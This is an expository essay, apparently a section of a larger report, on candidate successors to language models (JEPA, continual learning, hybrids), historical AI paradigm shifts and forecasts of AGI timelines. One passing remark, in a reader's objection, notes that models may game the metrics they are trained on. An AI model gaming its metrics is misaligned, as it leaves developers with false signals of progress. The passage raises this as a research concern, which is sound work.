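Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, left Meta after 12 years to build an alternative to language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun often estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in all. The estimate overstates the difference between the child and the chatbot, since one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence without any of this visual data.

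LeCun has also argued that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of putting the answer beyond repair, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1% and n is 9,000, that probability is about one in 8,000. Yet DeepSeek's model solved 71% of its contest problems with responses of about 9,000 tokens. Irreparable errors must therefore be much rarer than 0.1% per token, probably because reasoning models correct many of their mistakes.

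His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It is a design for a world model, a learned internal model of an environment that a system uses to predict the results of its actions. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a compact description of the frame, which can leave the leaves out. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small one that works as follows:

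1. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers.
2. A predictor takes the list for the current frame and the action taken, and predicts the list for the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from the real next frame.
4. That difference would be zero if the encoder gave every frame the same list, but the lists would then be useless. To prevent this failure, called collapse, training adds a penalty when the lists for different frames don't spread out in a bell-shaped cloud.
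5. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and runs many random sequences of actions through the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, tries variations on them, carries out the first few actions of the best one, and then plans again.

The quantity that training reduces is therefore

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

where ẑ is the predicted list, z is the actual one, R is the penalty against collapse, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

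LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris. According to Fortune (2025), he became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. In March 2026, when AMI was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors.

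The clearest published advantage of JEPAs is speed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a system that generates pixels needs about four minutes. Maes and colleagues' model has only 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and makes a full plan in under a second. It beat a world model built on a much larger pretrained encoder at pushing a block into place, but it did slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm and could plan only a short way ahead.

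*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) rebuilt the model for the video game Super Mario Bros. and ran into this limit. The rebuilt model predicted the next five steps well and could bring Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but when the goal was further into the level, Mario could not reliably get over the first major obstacle.

A team that includes LeCun and others at AMI has since found a partial remedy. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its predicted states become intermediate goals for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three.

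One reason is that the lowest level's measure of distance hardly changes until the robot is close to the goal, so the planner can't use it to measure progress. The higher levels drop details such as the position of the legs, and their distances fall steadily as the robot moves along the corridors towards the goal. But success stayed at about 21% when the single-level planner used distances from the three-level model's upper levels. A planner that divided up the route but used the same description at every level did roughly half as well as the full system.

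Three levels did badly at block pushing, however, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. On videos of real robots, the model at first encoded the background and failed to track the robot. The team fixed this by also training it to infer which action connected two frames. Zhang and colleagues scored the model's plans for these robots against recordings, but have not yet tested them on a physical robot.

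Meta, the company LeCun left, has tested a JEPA on real robots. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given one picture of the goal, a real robot arm grasped, lifted and moved objects, succeeding more often with larger models. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve tasks that involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

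They also fitted a scaling law for the error of the predictions:

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

If γ is zero, this is the ordinary law for language models, with α equal to −a. Otherwise the exponent changes with compute. Zholus and colleagues report that the law predicted the quality of models well beyond the range they used to fit it. But the law describes only the predictor, which runs on top of a fixed encoder. The previous version of that encoder did not give predictable scaling.

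The most serious reply to LeCun is that world models may not require his architecture. World Labs, a company co-founded by Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet, released a generative world model in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes, and that improves with more training compute. If generative models keep improving with compute, JEPA may make planning more efficient without being necessary for it. None of the JEPAs above writes code or proves theorems, so they support LeCun's claims about robots much better than his claim that language models are a dead end.

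### Learning from experience

A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away, and writing better instructions for the next one. A user can give the model notes about earlier mistakes, but learning a skill like the saxophone also takes practice.

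Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, thinks this defect is fundamental. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed left one AI start-up, Keen Technologies, to found another, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The founders' "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating the approximation.

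Researchers at Richard Sutton's new lab want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, whereas a single H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. The lab's algorithms are meant to learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) describes the venture as still in its earliest stages.

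Continual learning faces two problems. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new overwrites weights that stored earlier learning. In loss of plasticity, a network that has already learned many things becomes worse at learning the next one. Sutton's best-known result concerns the second problem. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a network to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from as high as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers.

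Their solution, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The program scores each hidden unit by how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are. Every so often it replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the program protects the unit from replacement for a while so it has time to become useful. After thousands of pairs, a network trained this way still learned new ones well. The method also helped a simulated walking robot cope with repeated changes in the friction of the ground. Some simpler methods that keep the weights small also prevented part of the loss in learning ability.

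Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The ImageNet experiment doesn't show that, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered the old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

Developers can also work around frozen weights by giving a model a longer working memory, having it keep notes, and training a new version every few months on what users did with the last one. How far this can go is uncertain. Asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might stay excellent at whatever people put into a benchmark but generalise poorly beyond it, with continual learning unsolved, though he thought this unlikely.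 If developers solve continual learning by updating the weights of a pretrained transformer, Genewein and colleagues would call the result an evolution, and Sutton would have been right about the defect but wrong that fixing it required a thorough reworking of deep learning.

### Symbols and neural networks together

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn general rules. In one of his early experiments, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. When given 1111, it output 1110. The correct setting for the last output unit had been off in every training example, so the network had learned to keep it off. A symbolic program that contains the rule "output equals input" avoids this error because the rule applies to any value. Marcus therefore wants hybrid systems, in which neural networks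 handle perception and association while symbolic programs handle explicit rules and facts.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is one of the best results from combining a language model with symbolic reasoning. In January 2024 it solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program had solved ten. A symbolic engine derived everything that followed from the known facts, and if that didn't produce a proof, a language model added a new point or line to the diagram.

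Eighteen months later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary prose without a symbolic engine. This is the strongest evidence against Marcus's position. Something similar happened in machine translation, where Wilks expected statistical methods to need symbolic knowledge, but larger neural networks worked without it.

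Marcus answers that leading models now write and run programs to check their work, which makes them hybrids. That description is reasonable, but it weakens his forecast of a successor, because a language model can learn to run programs without changing its architecture or training method.

### A missing principle of learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and Ilya Sutskever both think that people learn in a way nobody has yet reproduced. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, whereas people invented language, mathematics and science without such text to imitate. In his account, most of the human brain starts with little knowledge and learns within a lifetime by building a model of the world and planning with it. A smaller, older part, including the brainstem and hypothalamus,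 supplies innate rewards that steer the learning. He expects the learning algorithm to be fairly simple and thinks it could need far less compute than language models do.

No one has built such a system, so the best evidence for it is the brain, which proves that some physical system can learn this way. The algorithm may still be complicated, since evolution may have built in a great deal that researchers would have to rediscover. Reasoning models also weaken the claim about imitation, because RL lets them learn from whether their own attempts worked. Byrnes can still reply that people chose the problems and wrote the text that made the first successful attempts possible.

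In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers, and doubted that 100 times more scale would transform what models can do. He stressed that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

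His company, Safe Superintelligence, has not published the method it is working on, so there is no result to assess. Since the interview, Anthropic's much larger Mythos model has improved on its predecessors by more than his remarks would suggest, though better methods account for part of the gain. His complaint about generalisation has held up better, because a year later models were still less useful at unfamiliar work than their benchmark scores implied.

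### The case that no successor is needed

Patel had argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities made language models much less useful than they looked. In November 2026 he announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks the missing abilities matter. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he now thinks that existing models will soon be good enough at AI research to find the missing abilities.

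He bases this on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Ord had objected that current systems prove things but show very little sign of asking profound questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does because AI companies mostly want to know which recipe works better, whereas mathematicians want understanding. He thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas can achieve a lot in AI research. His example is the transformer, which a friend at Anthropic believes researchers could have invented two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

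One reader objected that anyone who used AI in a real job would see how limited it was. Patel agreed that models are worse than people at almost everything, but said that narrow progress in AI research would produce general progress in AI. Another reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into metrics that a model can improve on without gaming them, and in producing the data to do so. Patel answered that good metrics already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

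He cited a study he had paid for, which compared the datasets and architectures of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain to the transformer, but the two findings are compatible because the transformer already existed in 2019.

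Wu's objection is still the hardest to answer. Loss on unseen text is easy to measure, but it wouldn't show whether a model can learn a job. Models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, which is the work Wu had in mind. Automated researchers could run many more small experiments than people can, but they would still need the compute to test a new architecture at large scale.

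Patel's argument is also compatible with a paradigm shift, since language models could help discover a new way of learning that then replaces them. A stronger claim is that the existing combination of pretraining and RL will be enough by itself. One reason to believe this is that reasoning models, which developers first built for mathematics and simple coding, turned out to be useful for much else.

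### Results that would decide the matter

| Proposal | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | A JEPA controls unfamiliar robots through long tasks better than a generative model with the same data and compute | Generative models plan as well for the same compute |
| Continual learning (Sutton) | An agent improves at a job for months by updating its weights, keeps its old skills, and beats a frozen model with good notes | Frozen models with notes and regular retraining improve as fast as new employees |
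| Hybrid systems (Marcus) | A hybrid's lead over a purely neural system grows as both get more compute | Neural networks without tools apply rules reliably to cases unlike their training data |
| Brain-like learning (Byrnes) | A system with no human text works out substantial mathematics or science from its own experience | Language models open up new fields and keep building on them without new human text |
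| Better generalisation (Sutskever) | A new method reaches expert skill with as little practice as a person needs | Larger models trained with existing methods reach it with equally little practice |
| No successor | Models built with the existing recipe learn unfamiliar jobs as well as people do | Automated research keeps raising benchmark scores while learning on the job hardly improves |

A fair test would compare each candidate with language models at several levels of compute. Of these candidates, only JEPA has its own published scaling law. Its error can't be compared directly with a language model's loss because the two models predict different things, so the test would have to compare success at the same tasks. It would also have to allow for scale, because Meta's models began to handle objects in simulation at 10²² operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the estimated training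 compute of Claude Mythos Preview.

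## Whether forecasters could have seen the transitions coming

The table compares seven completed transitions. The last was an evolution rather than a paradigm shift, but forecasters faced the same problem with it.

| Transition | Sign of a stall | First competitive result of the successor | General adoption | Who predicted the stall | Who predicted or backed the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
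| Perceptrons to symbolic AI | Early 1960s | No common test | About 1970 | Minsky and Papert | Minsky, Papert, ARPA |
| Expert systems to machine learning | 1984–1987 | No single result | 1990s | Dreyfus, Chandrasekaran | Stanford group, as an aid to writing rules |
| Rule-based to statistical translation | 1966 | 1992–1993 | 2007 at Google | ALPAC | Weaver, then the IBM group |
| Hand-designed image features to deep networks | 2012 | 2011–2012 | 2013 | No clear forecast | Hinton and colleagues |
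| Statistical to neural translation | 2013–2016 | 2014 | From 2016 at Google | Wilks | Neural network researchers since the early 1990s |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | None in the scores | 2017 | About 2019 | Groups seeking parallel designs | Vaswani and colleagues; others backed convolutions |
| Larger pretraining to reasoning training | November 2024 | September 2024 | 2025 | Kaplan and colleagues, far too early | Brown, Aschenbrenner |

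In each case the successor, or its main idea, was known before the transition. Weaver suggested statistical translation four decades before Candide, and attention began as an improvement to the recurrent translation systems it later replaced. So forecasters had to choose among known methods, most of which failed, rather than imagine a new one.

The cases differ in how much warning a stall gave. Rule-based translation had made little progress for about 25 years before statistical methods became competitive. In image recognition, the stall and the successor method appeared in the same contest results. Recurrent networks were still setting translation records in 2016, and o1 came out before the reports that pretraining had hit a wall. Genewein and colleagues expect a shift to follow a ceiling, which fits the older cases much better than the recent ones.

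Forecasters also had less and less time to react. The time from a first competitive result to general adoption fell from about 14 years for statistical translation to two years for neural translation and one year for deep networks on ImageNet.

### Four different forecasts

People who argue about whether these transitions were predictable often mean different things by "predictable." A forecaster can try to predict whether a method will stall, when it will, what will replace it, or whether progress as a whole will continue, and forecasters' records differ across these questions.

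Critics did best at predicting that a method would stall. Dreyfus, Chandrasekaran and Wilks all identified real limits years ahead. Critics also raised false alarms, which are easier to forget. Many people took the proofs about single-layer perceptrons to apply to all neural networks, and Kaplan and colleagues conjectured a limit that GPT-4 later passed. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) admits to having been fairly sure, in about 2021, that a model trained to predict text could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By 2025 the only limit Carlini could still think of that might hold was that language models can't generate new knowledge, but they have since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

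Dates were much harder to predict. Dostert's forecast for machine translation was wrong by decades. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970s prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Drew McDermott's sketch of an AI winter got the timing roughly right, but he thought such a winter unlikely. The timing often depended more on money and hardware than on the method's technical limits, which is why Schank did well by thinking about who was paying.

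Most of the people who correctly predicted a successor paradigm were building it. Forecasters can't easily learn from their success, because people building other things were just as confident. LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Byrnes currently favour four different successors to language models. Some of their ideas could be combined, but most of the four are probably wrong about what language models most lack.

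Predictions that overall progress would continue have generally been right since 2012, although forecasters often underestimated the rate. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated progress in mathematics, and METR's seven-month doubling time was too slow for progress on long tasks. The same prediction would have been wrong for translation in 1966 and for neural networks in 1969. In both cases, the old method stalled and a better one took almost two decades or more to arrive.

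### When science shows the limit in advance

The historian Edward Constant studied how jet engines replaced propellers, and in 1980 he introduced the term "presumptive anomaly". A presumptive anomaly occurs when a technology still works well, but science indicates that it will fail under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do much better. Engineers then have a reason to look for a replacement before anything has gone wrong.

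A propeller's tip circles at speed u while moving forward with the aircraft at speed v, so it moves through the air at √(v² + u²). The tips of a three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute circle at about 220 metres per second. On an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, they move through the air at 297 metres per second, which is about the speed of sound at high altitude. Mentour Pilot's *The Supersonic Race* explains that drag at that speed saps engine power. Propeller aircraft were still improving when Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, and in 1939 one set a speed record that lasted 30 years. The first jet aircraft, which flew that same year, was slower.

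People could also misjudge from the science how far a limit extended. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mach 1 Assaulting the Barrier*, in 1935 the aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a reporter a graph of a wing's drag shooting up "like a barrier" near the speed of sound. The graph was right for the wings of the time, but the phrase suggested a limit on flight itself. NASA traces the Bell X-1, which broke the sound barrier in 1947, to 23 years of research on high-speed aerodynamics.

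Recurrent networks are the clearest AI case of a presumptive anomaly. They produced the best translations available, but anyone could work out that processing text one word at a time would waste chips built for parallel work. Several groups were already looking for an alternative.

Perceptrons had an even firmer argument, since Minsky and Papert proved their limit mathematically. Like Hilton's graph, the proof applied to one design, but people extended it to a whole family of designs. IBM's three-word window was also a real limit, but Wilks was wrong about what would remove it. The objections to expert systems were good arguments but included no numbers. Nobody seems to have had a comparable argument against hand-designed image features.

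Carlini contrasts language models with towers and hot air balloons, which physical laws prevent from reaching the moon. No such law is known for language models, though he still expected some unknown obstacle to appear. The finite supply of human text comes closest to such a limit, but it limits only pretraining on that text, and RL and synthetic data both provide other material to learn from. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors would also imply a fundamental limit, but the results of reasoning models have already undermined it.

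Constant's definition also covers evidence that a different system would do much better. In AI, this evidence has come from comparing how steeply the old and new methods improve with scale, as Koehn and Knowles did for neural translation and Gundlach and colleagues did for transformers. Both teams published after the new method had become dominant, but people could have run similar experiments earlier.

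### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton proposed a rule for choosing the winning approach. He argued that over the long run, general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In his account, building in knowledge satisfies the researcher and helps at first, but then it stops helping, and a breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

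Expert systems, Cyc, hand-designed image features and the move from translation rules to statistics all fit the essay's argument. They are weak tests of it because the essay came after them, but later developments also fit. General language models solved olympiad problems without AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, and reasoning training replaced human examples with practice on problems.

The rule is less useful when both competing methods learn from data, as with phrase-based and neural translation, or LSTMs and transformers. In those cases, applying the rule means measuring and comparing how well each method uses additional compute. Human design also still mattered, since convolutional networks succeeded partly because of the structure people had built into them.

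Using a lot of computation doesn't guarantee that a method will succeed. Japan's Fifth Generation project scaled up inference, a form of search, but was still limited by its hand-written rules. The rule also doesn't predict when a method will succeed. A forecaster who applied it in 1969 would have backed neural networks and waited more than 40 years for them to take over image recognition. Its implications are also unclear for language models, which use enormous amounts of compute but learn mostly from text that people wrote.

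### How often trends jump

AI Impacts studied AlexNet as part of a wider investigation of sudden progress, published in 2020, which covered nearly 40 technological trends. The researchers looked for events that put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. They found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons equaled thousands of years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. The list also includes a very large steamship, the *Great Eastern*, and the George Washington Bridge, which required more a decision to build on a larger scale than a new principle.

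On average, a trend had a jump of more than a century's worth of progress about once in a thousand years. AlexNet's jump was much less than that, at three to six years' worth. The frequency of century-sized jumps is probably even lower for a typical technology, because the researchers chose many trends after people had suggested them as examples of sudden progress. If AI's next paradigm resembles the earlier ones, forecasters should expect a change in the rate of improvement more than a huge immediate jump. The study didn't measure how likely a change of rate is.

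### The record of predicted dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Experts in 2012 also gave much the same answers as experts in earlier decades, who had been wrong. This suggests that people were picking dates that felt comfortably far off instead of calculating them.

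Forecasts based on computing power may have done better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls their record surprisingly good in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. However, Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions look good mainly because many forecasters now agree with them. One advantage of their reasoning was that it didn't depend on knowing which paradigm would use the computing power.

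In recent years, forecasters have mostly erred the other way, underestimating the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the same panel predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

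The AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%. That is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, though the scenario begins in 2025 and has not been tested by a paradigm shift.

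### Alexander's estimate of the wait

Some people think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far away because it needs a new paradigm. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, grants that AGI needs a new paradigm but disputes that it is therefore far away. If language models were a mistake, AGI needs something as revolutionary as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote. If the mistake is more fundamental, AGI needs something as revolutionary as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

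To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is equally likely to be any point in the interval between two paradigms. If t years have passed and s remain, then t/(t + s), the share of the interval already over, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. This gives

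P(no successor for s more years | t years so far) = t/(t + s)

At the median, t/(t + s) = 1/2, so s = t. At the 25th percentile, the successor has a 75% chance of not having arrived, so t/(t + s) = 3/4 and s = t/3. If the current paradigm has lasted nine years, the median wait is nine more years, and there is a 25% chance of a successor within three. If it has lasted 16 years, the median wait is 16 more years, and there is a 25% chance of a successor within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who insist on a new paradigm should give a 25% chance that it will come within three to five years.

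The results depend heavily on where the clock starts:

| Starting point | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 years | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | 40 | 13.3 years | 40 years | 360 years |

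Someone who thinks AGI needs a better learning rule than backpropagation can use the same formula to justify predicting a long wait. The choice of row depends on a judgement about what language models lack, which has to come from outside the formula.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the method uses a single data point and ignores how far apart earlier advances were. One pointed out that if the successor really will arrive in nine years, then in eight years the formula will give a median wait of 17 more years when only one remains, so a forecast that is correct now will get worse as the event approaches. Another replied that this is the right way to reason when the rate is unknown, as when a player waits for a rare item in a video game. The first reader accepted this but said that AI is not such a case, because the intervals between its past advances are known.

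Using those intervals changes the estimated chance of a very long wait more than the chance of a transition in the first few years. Dhar's history has three transitions in about 55 years, an average of one every 18 years. If new paradigms arrive at random at that constant rate, there is a 25% chance of one within 5 years, a 50% chance within 12 and a 90% chance within 41. So a substantial chance of a new paradigm soon doesn't depend on Lindy's law, though three transitions are a tiny sample.

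A bigger problem is that Alexander's list was chosen in hindsight. It runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer to chain of thought, and includes only ancestors of today's models. It leaves out expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, although they took up much of the field's effort for years. People also recognise a paradigm late. Few saw in 2017 how much the transformer would matter, so its successor may already have been published.

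The estimate also concerns only the next paradigm, and more might be needed after it. If shifts as large as the transformer came at random about every seven years, the chance of at least one within three years would be 35%, but the chance of at least two would be only 7%.

Alexander also argues, without relying on the formula, that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped converting resources into results efficiently. While language models still improve with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk switching. If the models stop improving, he predicts that laboratories will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and that progress will then resume from the same point at the same rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist.

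This fits the years since 2012 fairly well, apart from the claim about the rate, which rose sharply with AlexNet, but not the earlier cases, in which the pause lasted decades. Alexander can reply that the field is now far larger and richer. But existing computers will only help a successor that suits them. Sutton's proposed agent, which would learn without storing data, would be poorly suited to data centres designed to train on huge batches of stored text. A method that learns mainly from robots would also have to wait for the robots to collect data.

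### What current forecasts assume about a new paradigm

Published dates for AGI now differ by decades. In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median of 2050 and superforecasters 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey's definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on Metaculus, who used a different definition, gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026.

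The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates of these, though it doesn't assume that language models are complete. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo names continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible gaps. He thinks companies could automate AI research without closing them, partly by pooling what all their deployed agents learn, and that the faster research would soon produce the missing paradigm shifts. Sceptical forecasts usually assume that a new paradigm must come before AI research can be automated.

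The group's forecasts have quickly moved earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete was 2031. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

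Most of the methods in the update extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, so an ability that AI lacks would change the result only if it had already slowed those trends. That is reasonable for a forecast about the next year, but less so for the further claim that there is a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The trends may leave out tasks that depend on learning a job over months.

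Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put these questions to Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI systems do the research. Erdil's main doubt is whether better AI can keep speeding up research for long when compute and real-world data are roughly fixed.

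The transformer partly supports both Erdil and Kokotajlo. Its advantage grew with scale, so researchers with a fixed supply of compute could easily miss a similar successor, which favours Erdil's view. But small experiments were enough to detect its steeper slope, and automated researchers could run thousands of them. If slopes measured in small experiments usually hold at large scale, Kokotajlo's fast sequence becomes much more plausible. If they often don't, each promising candidate will need a trial that uses a lot of compute, and the search for a new paradigm can go only about as fast as the supply of compute grows.

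## Indicators that would reveal diminishing returns

In several earlier transitions, outsiders saw that the old method had stalled only after its successor arrived. Developers now measure far more than the builders of expert systems did, so diminishing returns to scaling might be visible sooner. Signs could appear in training results, in the supply of compute and data, or in how companies use them, though any of these signs can be a false alarm.

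A power law already predicts shrinking gains, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, so an indicator is useful only if it compares results with the established trend.

### Training error against the scaling law

The most direct test compares a large model's loss with the loss predicted from smaller models. Suppose a small model's loss is 2.80, the scaling law's minimum loss is 1.80, and its exponent for compute is 0.17. With 100 times the compute, the law predicts a loss of 2.26. If the large model reaches only 2.35, the developer has used 100 times the compute to get a loss that the law predicted for 34 times. One such result could be bad luck, but several in a row would be strong evidence of diminishing returns.

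A loss higher than predicted can be a false alarm, usually caused by the training settings or the formula. Hestness and colleagues closed much of a similar gap by changing the batch size and learning rate. A formula without a floor on the loss also predicts values that are too low at large scale. GPT-4's loss matched the prediction in 2023, and that is still one of the clearest public results from a leading company. OpenAI did not publish the loss of GPT-4.5.

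### Benchmark scores against compute

Outsiders can more easily compare benchmark scores with pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores on six tests from about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, because developers tune them differently in the later stages. The researchers therefore set the average aside and estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed:

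q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(c + bz)))

- z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, so it rises by 1 with each tenfold increase.
- q is the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed.
- y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, and H is the distance from there to its ceiling.
- c and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. Since b cannot be negative, the curve never falls.

At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 54% on hard competition mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

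To see whether the relationship holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more new models than expected beat the old curve. Adding models released up to March 2026 raised the mathematics curve mainly at the high-compute end, the opposite of what diminishing returns would produce.

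The stability of the other four tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because this check detects improvement much better than decline. If every new model had scored below the old curve, the share would have been 100%, only two points from 98%. To look for falling returns, a forecaster should refit the curve in each period and check whether it has flattened at high compute.

The method also requires knowing how much compute went into each model. Zhang and colleagues got a similar curve for closed models on a science test, but they could include only models whose compute was known. Overestimating a model's compute can make its performance look disappointing, and people who thought GPT-4.5 was a full generation beyond GPT-4 made roughly this mistake.

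### How a test's ceiling imitates a plateau

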